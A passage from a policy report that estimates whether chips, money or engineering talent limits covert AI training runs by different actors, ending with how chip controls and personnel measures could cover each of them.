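Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, but it doubted that the growth could last that long. It compared decentralized training with two existing networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak speed, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. A network with the same investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 operations. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's raw speed doesn't translate directly into AI training, so the Folding@home estimate may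 be too high.

Growth has since been slower than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had trained about 16 months earlier. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. At that pace the gap would never close, though two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a much bigger project, suited to large companies with plenty of chips. It describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The fibre network between the sites would cost about $410 million, compared with some $240 billion for the buildings and computers, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI acknowledged that saving checkpoints, scheduling work and synchronizing sites would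 all become more complicated, but assumed that engineers had already solved how to coordinate chips inside each data centre. The exercise therefore doesn't show whether a less experienced company could do the work.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training changes where an operator can put its chips without reducing the number it needs, and because the largest companies can quickly adopt any method a smaller rival invents.

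Talent may not make up for a large shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' models. It concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for the shortage, although it describes its evidence as limited. Inventing methods takes experiments, which need chips, and the leaders can also hire good researchers. Copying can work, as when a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, and they keep advancing while a follower trains.

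The opposite view, that talent runs out first, is more often implied than argued. Rao implied it by saying that ordinary businesses would lack the hundred-person infrastructure teams of a large laboratory. The White House Council of Economic Advisers came close to this view in 2025, when its *AI Talent Report* found that job postings for AI software skills grew by 31.7 percent a year between 2015 and 2022, while relevant degrees grew by between 3 and 9 percent. But those postings cover far more than engineers who train models, and people can move into AI from other fields. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* forecasts shortages of particular skills, but no hard limit on hiring by frontier companies before 2033. All of this evidence concerns lawful employers, and a covert one would find hiring harder, so talent could still be its binding constraint.

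### What chips and engineers cost

A lawful run on openly rented chips allows a simple comparison of the two costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November, so the run would cost about $2.1 million.

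Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. Ten engineers at that salary would cost $3.5 million a year.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-hours | Chip rental | Ten engineers for a year | Engineers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $0.2 million | $3.5 million | 94% |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $2.1 million | $3.5 million | 63% |
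| 10^25 | 7 million | $21 million | $3.5 million | 14% |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $207 million | $3.5 million | 2% |

The two costs are equal at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the compute Marin planned to use. Experienced engineers earn more than junior ones, but this changes little for the largest runs. Ten engineers at a hypothetical $1 million each would account for only 5 percent of the cost of a run at the American threshold. A team of 100 at the junior salary would account for 14 percent.

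Training across several sites raises the cost of chips. If eight replicas require 1.5 times the compute, as Epoch AI estimated, a run at the European threshold costs another $10 million, which is about three times the ten engineers' pay.

Good engineers can easily earn back their pay on a big run, so a company with more chips can afford to pay more for skill. Denain and Wu assumed that companies get 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed in pretraining. At 25 percent, the middle of that range, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $331 million. At 40 percent, it would cost $124 million less. On a run of 10^24 FLOP, the same improvement would save only $1.2 million, which is less than the engineers' pay.

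Changes in rental prices can also alter the cost of a run by far more than a small team costs. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a South Korean news article, reported that H100 rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that rise would add $41 million, or almost 12 years' pay for the ten engineers. Estimates also depend on whether they use advertised or transaction prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same week in October as the $2.74 transaction price.

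Sometimes even an actor with enough money can't get chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, all capacity for immediate rental was sold out in early 2026, for every type of chip. The price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in five months. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, and an operator with $207 million might have to wait a long time for that many.

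### Why published labour shares are higher

CEA gives a much higher figure for labour, 29 to 49 percent of the total costs of laboratories training frontier models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives the same range for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This range includes staff equity. Without equity, it is 21 to 33 percent.

These estimates include everyone who worked on developing a model, and the compute for experiments as well as the final run. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4, and the computing equipment for the whole project cost an estimated $90 million. If each contributor had worked for half a year at $350,000 a year, their pay would have been about $50 million, or 36 percent of the combined cost. Ten people working for a full year at the same salary would have accounted for 4 percent. The published shares are high because they cover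 hundreds of people developing something new, whereas the table assumes a small team that already has a method.

Newer company accounts give similar results. In figures that Epoch AI collected for 2025, staff accounted for 25 percent of combined spending on staff and research compute at the Chinese company MiniMax and 28 percent at its rival Z.ai. Only an upper limit of 41 percent is known for Anthropic, because the available figure combines staff with other expenses. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that all three companies spent more on compute than on everything else combined.

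Experiments raise the chip bill too. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's. A company that copies others should need fewer experiments, so its final run should take a larger share. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. If a newcomer's final run took 15 percent of its research compute, the total chip bill for a run at the European threshold would be about $140 million.

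These shares don't directly show which resource is the binding constraint. A company can spend 2 percent of its budget on engineers and still be unable to find one more it trusts. The cost figures do show that an operator able to afford the chips for a large run could also afford a small team, even at several times market pay. If talent limits such an operator, it is because suitable people refuse the work or can't be found in time.

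### Companies short of one resource

Chinese AI companies have skilled teams but too few advanced chips. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models, and CEA reports that the share of top AI researchers working for Chinese organizations rose from 11 to 28 percent between 2019 and 2022. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot's major releases usually come six months apart, and that the gap is expected to grow to 12 months or more if the company loses all its overseas computing. Its staff would be the same, so the delay would come from the lack of chips.

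That forecast comes from unnamed sources, and a total loss of overseas computing hasn't happened. But Z.ai has already missed a release date. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and might now have to wait until 2027. Chips may not be the only cause. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also made it harder for Chinese companies to train on their models' outputs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same two pressures, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

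Meta was in the opposite position in 2025, with vast numbers of chips and plenty of money, but it was unhappy with its latest models. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead a new laboratory. Sam Altman of OpenAI said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. At $2.95 an hour per H100, $100 million would rent enough chips for a training run nearly five times the size of the European threshold.

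Meta's hiring shows that a company can run short of talent before chips, but the people it wanted were mainly leading researchers. It already had engineers who could keep tens of thousands of chips training with little manual work. A covert operator copying a published method would need people more like those engineers. As of April 2026, Epoch AI was also unsure whether the hiring had paid off.

Covenant AI had a small, capable team and little computing power. Epoch AI estimated that its network ran at about a three-hundredth of the speed of a frontier data centre. Even that seems too high, because Covenant-72B would have taken about six days to train at that speed, and it took months. Renting enough H100s for the same amount of training would cost only about $1 million. With 20 times the compute, the same team might have completed a run at the European threshold, or it might have run into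 problems it couldn't solve.

Argonne is the best evidence that a lack of engineering talent can limit large-scale training. It had plenty of chips but got stuck on models of 20 and 80 billion parameters, though inexperience was only part of the problem.

### States

China would probably run short of advanced chips first. It has several laboratories able to train very large models, and the government could order them to cooperate. But if the government gave priority to a single concealed run at the American threshold, it could probably find the equivalent of 29,000 H100s among the chips already in the country by delaying other projects. Chip shortages therefore limit the number and size of China's large runs more than its ability to do one at all.

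The United States has both the chips and the people, so neither shortage would prevent a government project there.

Wealthy states without a major AI company are harder to judge because there is no public case to test conclusions against. They could buy chips, but only while exporting countries allow it. EconoTimes reported that in November Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to hold back server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. If a state already had the chips, talent might be the binding constraint, at least for a year or two. The state could shorten that delay by openly hiring foreigners for a lawful national project and later asking some of them to work on a secret one.

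### Large companies

A leading AI company has enough chips, money and engineers to carry out an unreported training run at today's legal thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days if they did nothing else. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50 times the cost of renting chips for a run of that size.

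These companies already employ people who train larger models lawfully. Electricity, chips and money limit their largest runs, but a run just over a threshold is small compared with their ordinary work. This judgment is more certain than those about the other actors.

Companies with many chips but no history of training large models, such as cloud providers, could well run short of talent before chips or money. Marin's ten employees took more than a year to prepare for a large run, and Mirendil's single researcher, who spent less than $10 million, worked among experienced colleagues. A patient cloud provider could probably build a team like either of these, so the shortage might delay it by about a year but not stop it.

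### Funded startups

Money for chips would limit most startups before engineering talent did. The best-funded decentralized-training startup had raised $50 million by mid-2025. If it had spent all of that on H100s at the November 2026 price, leaving nothing for staff, it could have trained a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the final training run had taken only the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax, it would have used between about 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold.

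Mirendil shows how quickly this can change. After raising $1 billion, a startup with the same spending pattern could afford a final run of roughly 5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough to pass the European threshold and might be enough to reach the American one. It would then be limited by how many chips it could rent or how many experienced people it had. Startups founded by veterans of large laboratories are less likely to lack skill, while one founded by outsiders could run short of chips and experienced people at about the same point. The ranking of these limits is therefore less certain for startups than for large companies.

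### Small groups and individuals

Money limits small groups far more than talent does. With $100,000, a group could rent enough H100s for about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than INTELLECT-1 used and about 1/200 of the European threshold. Even the best engineers wouldn't change that much, because perfect use of the chips would make the run only 2.5 times larger.

A group that tried to borrow chips from thousands of volunteers would find the project hard to conceal, because it would have to ask the public for help. Volunteers are also hard to attract. Covenant AI had trouble getting enough contributors even though it had a public reputation and paid them in cryptocurrency.

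### Adapting a model that someone else trained

All these comparisons assume that the operator needs to pretrain a model. Often it could start from an open-weight model and train it further for a particular purpose. The developer of that model has already solved the hardest engineering problems and paid for most of the chips.

The savings can be enormous. In distillation, a developer trains a model on answers written by a stronger one. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to improve several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models in this way. Epoch AI puts the amount of text needed at around 4 billion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that text takes

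6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9 = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

which is about 540 H100-hours, or $1,600. Generating R1's answers would cost extra. Alibaba had pretrained the original models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for one of this size takes about 4,500 times as much compute.

| Model | Parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 71.5% |
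| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model scored fairly close to its teacher, but the smaller ones scored much lower. Tests like these can also overstate how capable distilled models are. Epoch AI notes that small models often do worse on tasks that require broad knowledge, and that distillation doesn't replace the large-scale reinforcement learning behind the best reasoning models. It thinks distillation might reduce the compute needed across a wide range of abilities by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten.

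Adapting a model therefore can't replace a frontier training run for an operator that wants a better model than everyone else has, but an operator that wants one particular ability may not need a better model. If the best open-weight model almost has a dangerous ability, a small team could perhaps add what is missing with a few ordinary servers.

The developer of the stronger model can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best models private, but only if it hasn't released the weights. Adapting a model may also be legal. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most people who adapt a model would have no training run to report, and so nothing to conceal.

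### Matching oversight to the shortage

Relying on scarce talent to prevent covert training does not constrain the actors most able to do it, since leading companies and states with their own laboratories already have the engineers. The shortage mainly constrains newcomers who have acquired many chips but have little experience, and this constraint weakens as training software and AI agents improve. An authority can count chips, license their export and require sellers to keep records, but it has no reliable way to tell how close a team is to being able to manage a large run.

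Chips are easier to track, although the difficulty depends heavily on the compute threshold. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that governments could follow the chip purchases of the dozen or so companies with enough capacity for a frontier model. They added that cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing and could tell a government. This works well for the largest runs. A run the size of Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would occupy nearly 150,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's count in late 2025. A run at the European threshold would need about 2,900 H100s, or 0.02 percent, and far more than a dozen companies have that many.

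Records of purchases also don't reveal what the owner does with the chips. For companies that already have large numbers of them, the people who work there are a better source of information. Chip controls and personnel measures therefore cover different operators:

| Operator | Chip controls | Whistleblower protection and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | Little effect on one extra run | Useful where the law protects staff |
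| State with its own laboratories but limited chip imports | Limit the number and size of runs | Weak, because the state can control or threaten staff |
| Newcomer with many chips | Useful only before it gets them | Useful if it has to hire experienced outsiders |
| Startup that rents chips | Useful if cloud providers check large customers | Limited, because few people need to know |
| Small group adapting an open-weight model | Almost none | Almost none |

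A government that used only the chip controls would have little warning of an unreported run at a company whose purchases were all legal. If it used only the personnel measures, it would depend on staff in other countries being free to talk. Neither approach covers the last group in the table. For that group, a government would have to rely on decisions made before the weights became public, such as whether to release a model, and on rules about its use afterward.
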